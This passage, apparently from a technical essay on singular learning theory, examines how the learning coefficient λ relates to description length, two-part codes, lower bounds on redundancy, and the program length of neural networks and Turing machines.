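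Stochastic complexity is also a redundancy, but of a code that has no separate part for the weights. The average that defines the free energy is a probability distribution over data sets, so a sender and receiver who agree on a prior can use it to encode the data. The free energy is the length of the resulting message.

Watanabe proved that the stochastic complexity differs from λ log n − (m − 1) log log n by less than a constant for every n. For the upper bound, he replaced the loss on the random sample with its average, which can only increase the result, by Jensen's inequality. This leaves an integral of e^(−nK(w)) over the weights, and resolution of singularities determines how this integral changes with n. For the lower bound, he had to rule out lucky samples making the message much shorter. He showed that a weight setting's total excess loss on the sample can fall below half its expected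 value by only a bounded amount, on average over samples and for all settings at once. The lower bound therefore uses the same integral with n/2 in place of n. This changes the result by at most a constant, so the two bounds agree to within a constant.

His worked example is the network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), which has one input, two tanh units and four weights. The target is the zero function plus noise. After a change of coordinates, the excess loss near the origin becomes x²y⁶w² times a factor that is never zero, and the change stretches volume by |x·y³·w|. The rule (h + 1)/(2k) gives 1 for x, 2/3 for y and 1 for w, so λ = 2/3 with multiplicity 1. At a million data points, the leading term is 13 bits, compared with 40 bits for a regular model with four weights.

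Watanabe also used the fact that the stochastic complexity of n + 1 data points minus that of n is the average excess loss of a Bayesian learner on the next data point after seeing n. If this excess has a regular expansion, it is about λ/n. With λ = 50, it is about 0.05 nats after a thousand data points and 0.00005 nats after a million. Adding up λ/1 + λ/2 + … + λ/n gives the logarithmic term, roughly λ log n, just as the early mistakes of the prequential code add up to (d/2) log n in a regular model.

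The 2025 theorem adds a result about two-part codes, in which the first part describes one particular distribution that anyone can then use as a predictor. A Bayesian code spreads its message over all weight settings without selecting one network, so its length does not directly give the number of bits one trained network needs. Describing a single distribution is much closer to what an engineer does when compressing a weight file.

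Naming a single distribution usually has a price. Suppose a sender averages over all the grid points, weighted by the probabilities that determine their names. The average is at least as large as any one of the terms in it, so the resulting message is never longer than the two-part message. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe two-part codes as generally suboptimal among universal codes, and add that for neural networks the choice of grid itself affects the result. For the volume-based grid, the comparison with Watanabe's formula shows that the price stays bounded as n grows. (Whether some entirely different code could have a smaller leading term is another matter.)

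A poorly chosen code can lengthen the message by more than a constant. The variational approximation, a common shortcut in Bayesian statistics, treats groups of weights as independent. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) reports that this changes the coefficient of log n for singular models. The coefficient can only increase, because the approximate free energy equals the true one plus a divergence, which is never negative. In the ReLU example, only the product of two weights matters, so the low-loss settings lie along a curve, and a code that handles the weights separately cannot match its shape.

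Another inconvenience of the two-part code is that its grid depends on n. The sender and receiver must know how much data is coming before they can choose ε = a/n. Troiani and Murfet remove this dependence with a program inspired by the two-part code. The program draws a weight setting at random from the prior but reveals it gradually. Before producing the t-th data item, it narrows the region containing the weights until moving within the region changes the code length of any single item by at most 1/t² nats. These errors total less than 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … = π²/6, about 1.64 nats, however many items there are. The probability that this one program produces a given data set is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian average.

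The result also holds if the receiver doesn't already have the architecture, because the sender can include a computer program that describes the architecture and prior. The program's length depends on the model but not on n, so the leading term is still λ log n. For a real network the program might be long, but it would contain the code that builds the network, not the trained weights.

### Choosing between two solutions

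Training can end at minima with different losses and coefficients. For a minimum with loss L and local coefficient λ, the leading terms of the total message length are n·L + λ log n. At most one of two minima with unequal losses can reproduce q, so the theorem about two-part codes does not fully cover this comparison. The formula comes from Watanabe's free energy, which also applies when the model cannot reproduce q, under conditions discussed below.

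Suppose a simple solution has coefficient 10, and a complex one has coefficient 60 and a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats per data point. With n data points, describing the complex solution takes 50 log n more nats, but encoding the data with it takes 0.001·n fewer nats.

| Data points | Extra nats to describe the complex solution | Nats it saves on the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 100 |
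| 670,000 | 671 | 670 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 806 | 10,000 |

The simple solution gives the shorter message up to about 670,000 data points, and the complex one does beyond that. In the earlier free-energy example, with the same loss gap but coefficients only 10 apart, the crossover came at about 117,000. Apart from the slow growth of log n, the crossover is proportional to the difference in coefficients and inversely proportional to the difference in loss.

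Regular models also trade fit against description length, but every minimum of a given regular model has the coefficient d/2, so two minima differ in description length only through their curvature, which contributes a fixed number of bits. In a singular model the difference grows with n, so a solution with a slightly worse loss can remain preferable up to much larger n. Urdshals and colleagues call the switch from one solution to the other a phase transition, a term from Watanabe's work.

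In experiments on a toy network, the loss fell while the coefficient rose, both when a Bayesian learner received more data and when an ordinary training algorithm took more steps. The theory explains only the Bayesian case. In the formula, n is the number of data points in the message, and no theorem equates it with the number of training steps, so a crossover at 670,000 samples does not predict when a network will change during training.

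### What the theorem assumes

The requirement that the model can reproduce q exactly is called realisability, and the proof uses it to show that the best-fitting distribution approaches q at the rate 1/n. Without it, even the best grid point gives a longer message than q does, by a fixed amount per data point. An extra 0.01 nats per data point adds 10,000 nats over a million data points, more than the entire leading term for the regular model with 1,000 weights. It then makes more sense to compare the message with the best distribution in the model than with q. Watanabe extended the free-energy formula to such cases, and *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives a way to estimate the free energy when q is outside the model. The extension relies on relatively finite variance. Troiani and Murfet note that this condition requires all the best-fitting weight settings to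 give the same distribution, so it fails when two different distributions tie for best.

The loss must also be analytic in the weights, and the weights must lie in a closed and bounded region with nonzero volume. Without analyticity, the exponent λ may not exist. The proof assumes a finite number of possible outcomes. Urdshals and colleagues call this restriction severe, but they adopted it to simplify the exposition and see no fundamental obstacle to removing it.

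A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, and if the weights are bounded, that probability cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. The probabilities then have a floor, but its size depends on what counts as an outcome. The floor also affects the bounded remainder, through the constant C in λ log C.

The assumption that data points are independent fits language worst, because tokens in a text depend on the tokens before them. Urdshals and colleagues describe this assumption as a severe theoretical weakness for applications to language. Extensions to dependent data exist, but they usually require the source to be ergodic, meaning roughly that averages over one long sample converge to averages over the whole source. Natural language is probably not ergodic.

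To fix this, they treat a whole block of text, as long as the model's context window, as one data point. This suits pretraining, where the model trains on blocks that can reasonably count as separate draws. n then counts blocks instead of tokens. A trillion tokens make about 490 million blocks of 2,048 tokens, so log n falls from 27.6 to 20.0 nats. The difference of 7.6 nats per unit of λ does not grow with the data, so it is part of the theorem's remainder term.

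Using blocks makes the constants in the proof enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁶²³ possible blocks of 2,048 tokens, and the floor must be smaller than one divided by that number. The constant C in the proof is roughly one over the floor, so log C is at least about 22,000 nats. The proof therefore guarantees only that the remainder is below about 22,000·λ nats, while the leading term for a trillion tokens is 20·λ. The true remainder may be far smaller, since the bound assumes the worst case at every step, but the theorem does not establish that λ log n is the dominant part of the message at realistic amounts of data. This difficulty also arises outside this proof. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and develops bounds that hold at finite n.

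Treating blocks as data points also ties the result to the pretraining loss. Urdshals and colleagues caution that their framework does not yet account for abilities that a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also does not cover most tests of a model's abilities, which concern long responses to a given prompt rather than the average compression of internet text. They think it is plausible that the loss and the coefficient remain the leading quantities in those settings, but they leave the question open.

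## Is it an upper bound, a lower bound or neither?

The theorem about two-part codes shows that some code reaches a redundancy of λ log n, up to smaller terms, so λ log n is an upper bound on the redundancy of the best code. Information theorists call this an achievability result. It does not rule out a better code, which would require a converse, a proof that no code can go below a certain length. Because the constant term is unknown, the theorem bounds only how fast the best code's redundancy grows, not the number of bits at any particular n.

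Urdshals and colleagues expect better estimates of the coefficient to help researchers understand "the fundamental limits of compression", but that would require a converse. Troiani and Murfet extend the achievability result to a much larger class of descriptions. They study the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string the probability that a universal computer prints it when its input tape holds random bits. Short programs contribute most of this probability. They prove that minus its logarithm is at most the free energy F_n plus a constant, so λ log n again appears in an upper bound. The result is only an upper bound because their sampling program is one of infinitely many that might print the data, and every other program that does so adds to the string's probability. Watanabe's bounds on the stochastic complexity hold in both directions, but they concern the length of a single code,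 the Bayesian one.

No converse can hold for every distribution separately, because a code built from q has no redundancy on data from q, whatever λ is. If q is a fair coin, for example, the sender just writes down the tosses. Proving a converse therefore requires considering many distributions at once and showing that a code with short messages for some has long messages for most of the others.

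### The converse for regular models

Jorma Rissanen proved a lower bound of this kind for regular models. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) presents it as a generalisation of Shannon's coding theorem. The result holds if the boundary of the parameter range has no volume and some estimator of the parameters obeys the central limit theorem, so that its errors shrink like 1/√n. Then for any code and any small δ, the expected redundancy is at least (1 − δ)·(d/2) log n, except for a set of parameters whose volume goes to zero as n grows.

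The coin with unknown bias shows roughly why. With a million tosses, we can distinguish about 1,000 biases. A code with a redundancy of R bits at one of these biases must assign about 2^−R of its total probability to data typical of that bias. These fractions can add up to at most 1, so at most 32 of the 1,000 biases can have a redundancy below 5 bits, half the usual 10. With 10¹² tosses, we can distinguish a million biases, and at most about 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, can have half the usual redundancy.

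The exceptional set can include every bias that a computer can calculate, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/√2. A sender who suspects that the coin is fair can use the first bit of the message to say so and then write down the tosses. The redundancy is then 1 bit at every n for a fair coin, and the message is one bit longer than before for any other bias. For other computable biases, the sender can send a program that calculates the bias, and the redundancy stops growing once it reaches the length of that program. Dębowski (2009), in *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution*, notes that statisticians call this effect superefficient compression. There are infinitely many computable biases, but they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the set of them has no volume.

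Later versions describe the exceptional set more precisely. In *Information theory and superefficiency*, Barron and Hengartner (1998) start from Rissanen's result that the asymptotic redundancy of a code is at least (d/2) log n except on a set of measure zero, and derive that no estimation method can beat the usual accuracy except at a negligible set of parameters. For finite n, *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences* (2011) gives a lower bound on the probability, under Jeffreys' prior, that a source's redundancy exceeds a chosen level. Barron and colleagues also describe a version by Merhav and Feder that doesn't need the regularity assumptions and measures the exceptional set with a prior under which the data are hardest to compress, instead of by volume.

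### What carries over to singular models

Dębowski's own converse applies to any family of distributions with a prior over its parameters. For data generated from almost every parameter under the prior, even the shortest program that prints the data is longer than F_n, the length of the Bayesian code, once n is large enough. Barron and colleagues give a quantitative version for codes that transmit data item by item. If the parameter is drawn from the prior, the probability that another such code is ever more than k bits shorter than the Bayesian code is at most 2^−k.

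F_n exceeds the length of the data under q by an amount that grows as λ log n, so this is a converse for singular models, with λ as its coefficient. However, it holds only for almost every weight setting. In the coin model with probability of heads ½ + w²/4, only w = 0, the fair coin, has the lower coefficient of ¼, and the converse does not cover it because a single point has no volume. For a million tosses of the fair coin, ¼ log n is 5 bits, but the code that reserves its first bit for the fair coin has a redundancy of only 1 bit.

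The same happens in every analytic model. The Fisher information matrix has its largest possible rank, r, at almost every weight setting, because the rank drops only where certain analytic functions are all zero, and those places have zero volume. At almost every setting, λ is r/2, half the number of independent directions in which the distribution changes. So the converse confirms a parameter count at typical settings, but it does not apply at the more degenerate ones, where λ is below r/2 and neural networks are more compressible than their parameter count suggests.

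### A counting argument over the weights

Kraft's inequality gives another limit, which holds at a fixed tolerance without asymptotics. Assigning every weight setting in the permitted range W to one grid point within a fixed tolerance ε divides W into cells that do not overlap. Let s(g) be the fraction of W's volume in the cell of grid point g. In the volume code, g has a name of −log₂ s(g) bits. These names satisfy Kraft's inequality with equality, because the fractions add up to 1.

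Now fix any other prefix code for the grid points, with names of length ℓ(g). Suppose it saves at least k bits on a particular g, so that ℓ(g) ≤ −log₂ s(g) − k. Rearranging this gives

s(g) ≤ 2^−k · 2^−ℓ(g).

Summing both sides over all the grid points with such a saving gives the total volume of their cells on the left. On the right, the sum of 2^−ℓ(g) is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. The networks on which the rival code saves at least k bits over the volume code therefore occupy at most a fraction 2^−k of the weight space. For k = 20, this is less than one millionth.

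This is a form of what Dębowski calls Barron's "no hypercompression" inequality. Grünwald derives a simpler case by counting sequences of fair coin tosses and showing that at most a fraction 2^−k of them can be compressed by more than k bits.

The rival code doesn't have to use the grid. Suppose it can use any description, including a computer program, that reproduces a network's outputs to within a squared distance of ε. Two networks that fit the same description are each at most √ε from it in ordinary distance, so they are at most 2√ε apart, which is a squared distance of 4ε. The same proof then works with the volume around each network at tolerance 4ε in place of the volume of a cell. By the volume law, the wider tolerance lowers the limit by about 2λ bits when ε is small and m = 1.

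The rival code must be fixed before anyone chooses the network. Otherwise the sender could give the name "0" to whichever network was chosen. In a fixed code, giving one network a short name leaves less probability for the others. In the coin example at ε = 10⁻⁶, the fair coin's name was 4.2 bits long. A code that gives it a one-bit name is 3.2 bits shorter on about 1/19 of the weight range and about 0.9 bits longer everywhere else.

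### Trained networks are not typical draws

The inequality is informative about a network drawn at random from W, but such a network is usually useless, and trained networks take up a tiny part of the volume. Suppose a trained network has a 10,000-bit name in the volume code, so its cell occupies a fraction 2^−10,000 of W. A rival code could give that network a 1,000-bit name, because the inequality allows a saving of 9,000 bits on up to a fraction 2^−9,000 of W, which is far larger than this one cell. For a single network, the inequality excludes only savings of more than 10,000 bits, which are impossible anyway because a name can't have negative length.

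The proof works for any distribution over networks, not only for volume. The distribution that a training algorithm produces from random initial weights would be more useful. A network's reference length would then be minus the logarithm of the probability that training ends in its cell, and few training runs would produce a network with a description much shorter than its reference length. But this probability depends on the algorithm, the data and the number of steps, and the volume law does not determine it.

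Even where λ is known exactly, there are four reasons why λ(w*) log n can differ greatly from the length of the shortest description.

### Weights that come from a short seed

Watanabe's large example included a regular model with a million trainable weights and λ = 500,000. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator produces those weights from a 256-bit seed. The coefficient is still 500,000, and for a million data points the leading term is about 10 million bits. A receiver who has the generator can recover every weight exactly from the 256-bit seed alone. Otherwise, the sender can include the generator's program, which might take a few thousand bits.

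This doesn't contradict the counting inequality. The generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ networks, and if each takes about 10 million bits to name in the volume code, together they fill almost none of the weight space. The same effect occurs with computable coin biases. Dębowski's bounds imply that if a program of length K computes the distribution, the best description of n data points has a redundancy of at most K bits, plus a constant and the few bits needed to state n.

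Training can serve as the generator. Suppose someone trains a network to add numbers modulo 113 on all 12,769 pairs of inputs. A script that creates the table of sums, sets the random seed and runs the training algorithm would reproduce all the weights, provided the receiver has the same software and the computation is exactly repeatable. The script may be only a few kilobytes. For a language model, the sender would also have to include the training text, which is normally much larger than the weight file.

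### Another setting may compute the same function

The theorem uses the global coefficient, which can be smaller than the local one at the trained weights w*. The sender does not have to describe w*.

For example, take a network with one input and two tanh units, a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x), and let the target be tanh(x) plus noise. Training might find a setting such as a₁ = b₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 5, where the first unit outputs tanh(x) and the second contributes nothing. Small changes in a₁, b₁ and a₂ each alter the output in a different way, but b₂ has no effect while a₂ is zero. The coefficient is therefore 3/2.

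Two half-strength copies, with a₁ = a₂ = ½ and b₁ = b₂ = 1, also produce the same function. The loss rises quadratically with changes in the sum of the outer weights and in the average of the inner ones. Raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same amount has no effect. Raising b₁ and lowering b₂ by a small amount s changes the output only in proportion to s², so the loss grows as s⁴. The coefficient is therefore ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4, the lowest value for this target.

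A sender can do better than both. One unit is enough to represent the target, and a one-unit network has two weights and λ = 1. The sender and receiver can agree that the first bit of the message indicates whether one unit is enough.

| Description of the target | Coefficient of log n | Leading term at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, one switched off | 3/2 | 29.9 bits |
| Two units, half-strength copies | 5/4 | 24.9 bits |
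| One unit | 1 | 19.9 bits, plus 1 for the choice |

So even an architecture's global coefficient is not a lower bound on the growth rate, and this holds for every target that one unit can produce. If a network had 1,000 needed units, all with different inner weights, and 1,000 spare units, the settings in the first two rows would have coefficients of 1,500 and 1,250, and their leading terms would differ by about 5,000 bits.

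### A slope leaves out the starting point

The losses K = w² and K = (1000w)² both have λ = ½, and halving the tolerance adds half a bit to the description in either case. But the second loss has a low-loss interval 1,000 times narrower. If w ranges from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is one millionth, specifying the first interval takes 10 bits and specifying the second takes 20. This difference of 10 bits per parameter does not shrink as n grows. With a million such weights, the difference is about 10 million bits, as much as the leading term for a million data points.

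The formula that Troiani and Murfet quote for regular models contains this difference in its Fisher information term, ½ log det I. Multiplying the curvature by a million adds ½ log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 10 bits per parameter.

Comparing coefficients can therefore rank description lengths in the wrong order. The loss (1000w)⁴ has λ = ¼, half the coefficient of w², but at a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶, specifying its low-loss interval takes 15 bits, compared with 10 for w². The two lengths are equal only at ε = 10⁻¹², which corresponds to about a trillion data points. With less data than that, the loss with the lower coefficient needs the longer description.

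### A weight file does not grow

The leading term λ log n increases without limit as n grows, but a weight file has a fixed length. With 16 bits per weight, a file for d weights contains 16d bits. If the data come from the network in the file, sending the file gives a redundancy of 16d bits, however many data points follow. In a regular model, the leading term is (d/2) log₂ n bits, so sending the file takes fewer bits than the leading term once n exceeds 2³², or about 4.3 billion data points. If each data point is a block of 2,048 tokens, that is 8.8 trillion tokens.

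The crossing point lies at log₂ n = (bits per weight)·d/λ, so it depends strongly on the coefficient and the precision. For a regular model (λ = d/2) whose true weights have 4 bits each, it is at 256 data points. For a 16-bit network with λ = d/20, it is at 2³²⁰ data points, far more than anyone could collect.

The converse for regular models is consistent with this because it covers almost all real-valued weight settings, but not every one. A 16-bit format can represent at most 2^(16d) settings, and a finite set has zero volume, so every network that a computer stores belongs to the exceptional set. The volume law also describes continuous weights. With stored weights, once only one setting satisfies the tolerance, tightening it further doesn't make the description longer.

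### Using the network's own outputs as the target

So far the messages have contained data from an outside source, and the weights have served only to shorten them. To make the result about the network itself, we can have the network generate the data. For a network that maps inputs to predictions, we draw inputs from the data distribution and sample each output from the probabilities the network assigns. The sender and receiver both know the inputs, so the message contains only the outputs.

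The true distribution q is now the network's own distribution at w*. The model contains it by construction, so the realisability assumption holds, which it hardly does for real text. The excess loss K(w) is now the average divergence of the network at w from the network at w*. It is zero at w* and never negative, so the coefficient is defined even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. The first part of the two-part message specifies a predictor within about 1/n of the network. With ε = 1/n, this part has length λ log(1/ε), up to the same smaller terms as before, and describes the network's behaviour to tolerance ε. Here n only sets the precision of the description and no longer counts observations. The result is still an upper bound, and the four reservations still apply.

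The coefficient can change when the target changes. Suppose a model that gives heads probability ½ + w²/4 is fitted to a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time. The model's probability of heads cannot go below one half, so the best setting is w = 0. With the data as the target, the excess loss near w = 0 grows as 0.1·w², because any increase in the probability of heads makes the predictions worse, and λ is ½. With fair tosses generated by the model at w = 0 as the target, the excess loss grows as w⁴/8 and λ is ¼. Only the second value gives the number of bits needed to describe what the model does. The two targets give the same coefficient if the network reproduces the data distribution exactly.

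Models with equal loss on the data can also behave differently. If a coin is fair, a model that predicts heads with probability 0.6 has the same loss as one that predicts 0.4, so a description that only has to preserve the loss could replace one with the other. If the target is instead the first model's own outputs, the second model has an excess loss of about 0.08 nats per toss, and a description with a tolerance smaller than that has to distinguish them.

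In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) uses the network's outputs in this way to obtain a bound at finite tolerance. He considers yes-or-no labels and a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the weights. C(ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of weight volume in which the network's log-probabilities are within ε bits of those at w* on every possible input. Over N labels, the learner's expected total prediction error exceeds that of the network at w* by at most C(ε) + Nε bits. The proof keeps only these matching weight settings in the Bayesian average. Dropping the rest can only increase the calculated error, and each setting kept loses at most ε bits per label compared with w*.

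If C(0.001) is 20,000 bits, for example, the learner's extra error over a million labels is at most 21,000 bits. The bound holds for any N, and the inputs need not be independent draws from one distribution. C(ε) also includes the constant that λ leaves out. But the settings have to match on every input instead of on average, which can make the volume much smaller and C(ε) much larger. Bushnaq suggests restricting the requirement to inputs that the network might receive. He leaves open how to estimate C(ε) and whether it follows the same kind of law as the low-loss volume when ε goes to zero.

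## Does a low coefficient mean that the network runs a short program?

When a trained network has a low coefficient, many nearby settings of its weights behave almost the same. This could mean that the network uses few of its weights and therefore runs a short program, but that is hard to check because nobody can read off the program a network runs. For Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, we know the program and can work out how the coefficient depends on it.

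A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that looks at one square of the tape, and an internal state. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. A universal machine reads such a table from a second tape and follows it.

### Programs with misread entries

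Tables are discrete, so they have no low-loss volume. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) makes them continuous by letting the universal machine misread its instructions. Each entry in the table becomes a probability distribution over the values the machine might read there. An ordinary program is a corner of this space, where every entry has its correct value with probability 1. With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows with five free probabilities each, so the space has 30 dimensions.

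The machine draws a new sample each time it uses an entry, so it can misread an entry at one step and read it correctly at the next. The task is to answer a yes-or-no question about the input. Murfet and Troiani show that if a program always answers correctly when no entry is misread, the excess loss near that program is, up to constant factors, the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs.

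The excess loss scales with the square of the probability of a wrong answer because the target is defined to include random errors at some small rate μ. Without these errors, the excess loss would be roughly proportional to the probability itself, and the coefficients below would double. Even with them, the square describes the loss only when wrong answers are rarer than about μ. If μ is one in a million, a Bayesian learner would need more than about a million examples before these coefficients applied. The comparison between programs is the same whether wrong answers are rarer or more common than about μ, because all the coefficients double together.

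### A longer program with a lower coefficient

Suppose that only one entry can be misread, with probability t at each reading. If a single misreading can make the answer wrong, then for small t the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to t, and the excess loss is proportional to t². The coefficient is then ½, as it is for any loss that is quadratic in a single parameter.

Now suppose the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of this entry. A wrong answer takes at least s + 1 misreadings, and for small t the probability of that many is at most a constant times t^(s+1). The excess loss is therefore at most of order t^(2s+2). The values of t with a loss below ε fill an interval whose width is at least of order ε^(1/(2s+2)), so

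λ ≤ 1/(2(s + 1)).

The entry costs at most ½ if the program survives no misreadings, ¼ if it survives one, and 1/6 if it survives two. An entry the machine never uses costs nothing. (A simpler argument, which counts only the first s + 1 powers of t that must vanish from the loss, gives the weaker bound 1/(s + 2).)

Murfet and Troiani prove a version for many entries at once. They allow d_J chosen kinds of error and exclude all others. If the machine's output is correct on every input despite any s of these errors, then λ ≤ d_J/(2(s + 1)), where λ is the coefficient of the restricted model.

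This result means that lengthening a program can lower its coefficient. Take a program with 1,000 two-valued entries, each of which affects the answers in its own way, so that λ = 500. A second program runs the first one three times, reusing the same 1,000 entries, and takes a majority vote. Suppose the loop and the vote need 60 more entries. If a misreading spoils only the run in which it happens, the original entries now contribute at most ¼ each to λ. The vote doesn't protect the 60 new entries, which contribute at most ½ each. The second program's λ is therefore at most 250 + 30 = 280.

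| | Program run once | Three runs and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Coefficient | 500 | at most 280 |
| λ log n at a million data points | about 10,000 bits | at most about 5,600 bits |
| Bits needed to list the entries | 1,000 | 1,060 |

A Bayesian learner with enough data would prefer the longer program, but a sender who lists the entries would prefer the shorter one. They disagree because λ log n measures the precision needed to state the misreading probabilities. That precision increases with n, while the list of correct entries always takes the same number of bits.

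The assumption about misreadings is strong. In a Turing machine, one wrong instruction can send the head to the wrong part of the tape and damage later runs too. A misreading of the last instruction can also change the answer when no step remains to correct it. Murfet and Troiani therefore make no claim for the case in which every entry can go wrong. They expect voting to help when the voting mechanism itself is protected, but they do not calculate the coefficient of any machine that votes.

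### A worked example, and what it depends on

Murfet and Troiani work out the case of a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine has three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (accept and reject), so there are 30 kinds of error. They run it for two steps on six short inputs and check each kind separately. For 24 of the kinds, a single error never changes an answer. Their theorem gives these 24 a coefficient of at most 6, compared with 12 if the machine corrected none of these errors.

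Two errors together can still change the result. For example, on the input A, the machine may write a B over the A and then misread the row for "B, accept" as an instruction to reject.

Each of the other six kinds can cause a wrong answer on its own, so together they add exactly 3. The coefficient for all 30 kinds therefore lies between 3 and 9, well below the 15 of a regular model. Most of the harmless errors are harmless because they affect rows the machine does not reach in two steps, or symbols it never reads again. The example therefore shows mainly that unused instructions add little to the coefficient, and is only weak evidence that error correction also adds little.

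Murfet and Troiani also relate a machine's structure to the curvature of the loss. For each entry, they count how many single misreadings of it would change the answer on each input. If these counts are linearly independent across entries, the loss curves in every direction, and otherwise it has directions without curvature. They show that if a machine handles two groups of inputs with separate rows, the second derivatives of the loss that combine an entry from one set of rows with an entry from the other are all zero.

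Two machines that compute the same function can therefore have losses with different shapes, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm over another. The paper also compares two machines for the task of finding an A, but only for one kind of error, where both have a coefficient of ½.

All of this depends on the choice of universal machine. One could build a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in its own table. Errors in that part would then have no effect, and the loss would no longer reflect its structure. Changing the universal machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no corresponding result for the coefficient and doubt that one could expect it to have a canonical value.

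The argument about voting also doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. A slightly wrong weight has the same error every time the network uses it, so running the same weights three times and taking a vote corrects nothing. Three separate copies could outvote one faulty copy, but they have three times as many weights. In the simplest case, each copy has one weight, with errors u, v and z, and the excess loss is u²v² + u²z² + v²z², which is zero whenever two of the copies are correct. All three errors can then be as large as about ε^¼, so the volume is of order ε^¾ and λ = ¾. A single copy has λ = ½, so voting raises the coefficient in this case. Whether ordinary training favours some other form of error correction is an open question.

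### From volumes of weights to lengths of programs

Bushnaq approaches the question from algorithmic information theory, which studies learning and description in terms of program length. His bound on a Bayesian learner's error, described above, has a close counterpart for programs. If all strings of T bits are equally likely programs and a predictor needs only k of those bits, the other T − k bits can take any values, so at least a fraction 2^−k of the strings implement the predictor. A learner that starts from this uniform distribution and updates on the data therefore has a total expected error at most k bits above the predictor's own, however many labels it has to predict.

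The proof is the same as for networks, where the extra error over N labels was at most C(ε) + Nε bits. It uses only the strings that contain the predictor, instead of only the weight settings that match the network, so k replaces C(ε). (His full notation is C(w*, ε, f), where f is the architecture.) Unused weights therefore have the same role as unused bits, and neither proof needs a separate rule favouring simplicity.

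The programs can also have a limit on running time and memory. The learner is then compared with the best predictor within those limits, even if the process that generated the labels exceeds them. This version is closer to a neural network, which does a fixed amount of computation for each output.

Bushnaq asks whether one can convert between the two kinds of learner at a fixed price, as one can between programming languages. He divides the question into two conjectures:

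- A learner that uses programs does at most C(w*, ε, f) bits worse than any network, plus the length of a program that describes the architecture and small terms for limited precision.
- A learner that uses a neural network does at most k bits worse than any program of length k, plus the cost of setting up a simulated computer in the weights and a small term for precision.

He guesses that something like the first conjecture is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any desired precision. Troiani and Murfet's result on the Solomonoff distribution also supports this, since it relies on a program that draws the weights at random. For a fixed tolerance, the two-part code provides a more direct argument. Its grid gives short names to distributions that fill a large volume, and a program that contains the architecture, the rule for constructing the grid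 and one of these names can reconstruct the corresponding behaviour. A large volume therefore guarantees a short program. But the program may take an extremely long time to run, since it has to compute volumes across the whole weight space, and it need not resemble anything the network does.

Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false in general, because his definition of a network architecture includes families of polynomials with adjustable coefficients, which cannot simulate a computer. The conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers (the architecture of most language models) that write out intermediate steps and read them back. He expected such architectures to be enough, but had trouble with the weights the program doesn't use. The counting works only if these weights can take any values without disturbing the computation. They are usually connected to other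 parts of the network, and switching them off requires other weights to stay within certain limits. His constructions therefore multiply the program length by a factor greater than one. If the factor were 3, a 1,000-bit program would need 3,000 bits, and no fixed number of setup bits could cover the difference for all programs.

### Where the length of the program appears

Even if both conjectures held, they would concern C(w*, ε, f), not λ. For a countable list of programs, the penalty on a hypothesis depends on its share of the initial distribution and does not grow with the amount of data, n. For continuous weights, the leading term of the penalty is λ log n, and the initial distribution affects only the constant. One can object that program length therefore belongs in the constant and has no automatic connection with λ. The reply is that a uniform distribution over the weights of a network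 that simulates a computer already favours short programs, because they leave more weights free. In that case, using fewer weights could also mean a lower λ.

A network can run a long program and still have a low coefficient, depending on how it stores the program. Suppose it stores 1,000 bits as the signs of 1,000 weights, and clips each weight so that any value above 0.05 counts as 1 and any value below −0.05 counts as 0. ReLU units can do this exactly. If every weight is well away from zero, small changes have no effect, so the 1,000 weights add nothing to λ. Each sign still restricts its weight to about half of its range, so the program adds about 1,070 bits to the constant term. If the network stored the same information in 1,000 weights that each had to be finely tuned, λ would be 500.

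A network that a short program can produce doesn't necessarily have a low coefficient either. In the earlier example, a short program generated the weights from a 256-bit seed, and the coefficient was 500,000.

If some setting of the weights makes the network simulate a computer running a given program, the global coefficient for that program's function is at most the local coefficient at that setting. The global coefficient may be lower, because the network may have a more direct way to compute the function. A low coefficient is therefore little evidence of which program the network runs.

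### Matching the network on every input

C(w*, ε, f) requires a match on every possible input, whereas the low-loss volume requires a match only on average over the training distribution. Bushnaq suggests that C would presumably tend to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), where V(ε) is now a fraction of the whole weight space. He reasons that a solution that works outside the training distribution also works inside it, but one that works inside it often fails outside it.

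The premise is correct, but it implies the opposite conclusion when both quantities refer to the same network. If a setting matches all log-probabilities to within ε bits, its average divergence from the network is also at most ε bits. The settings that C counts therefore all lie within the low-loss region and fill a smaller volume, which takes more bits to specify.

For example, a model might answer yes or no using two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1. For an input (x₁, x₂), the log-odds of a yes are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The network has both weights at zero, so it always answers yes with probability ½. The training input is always (1, 1), so only the sum of the weights matters during training. Later, the input (1, −1) may also appear.

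| What a setting has to match | Bits at ε = 0.001 | Further bits to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence on (1, 1) | 3.8 | about ½ |
| Log-probabilities on (1, 1) | 9.5 | 1 |
| Log-probabilities on (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 20.0 | 2 |

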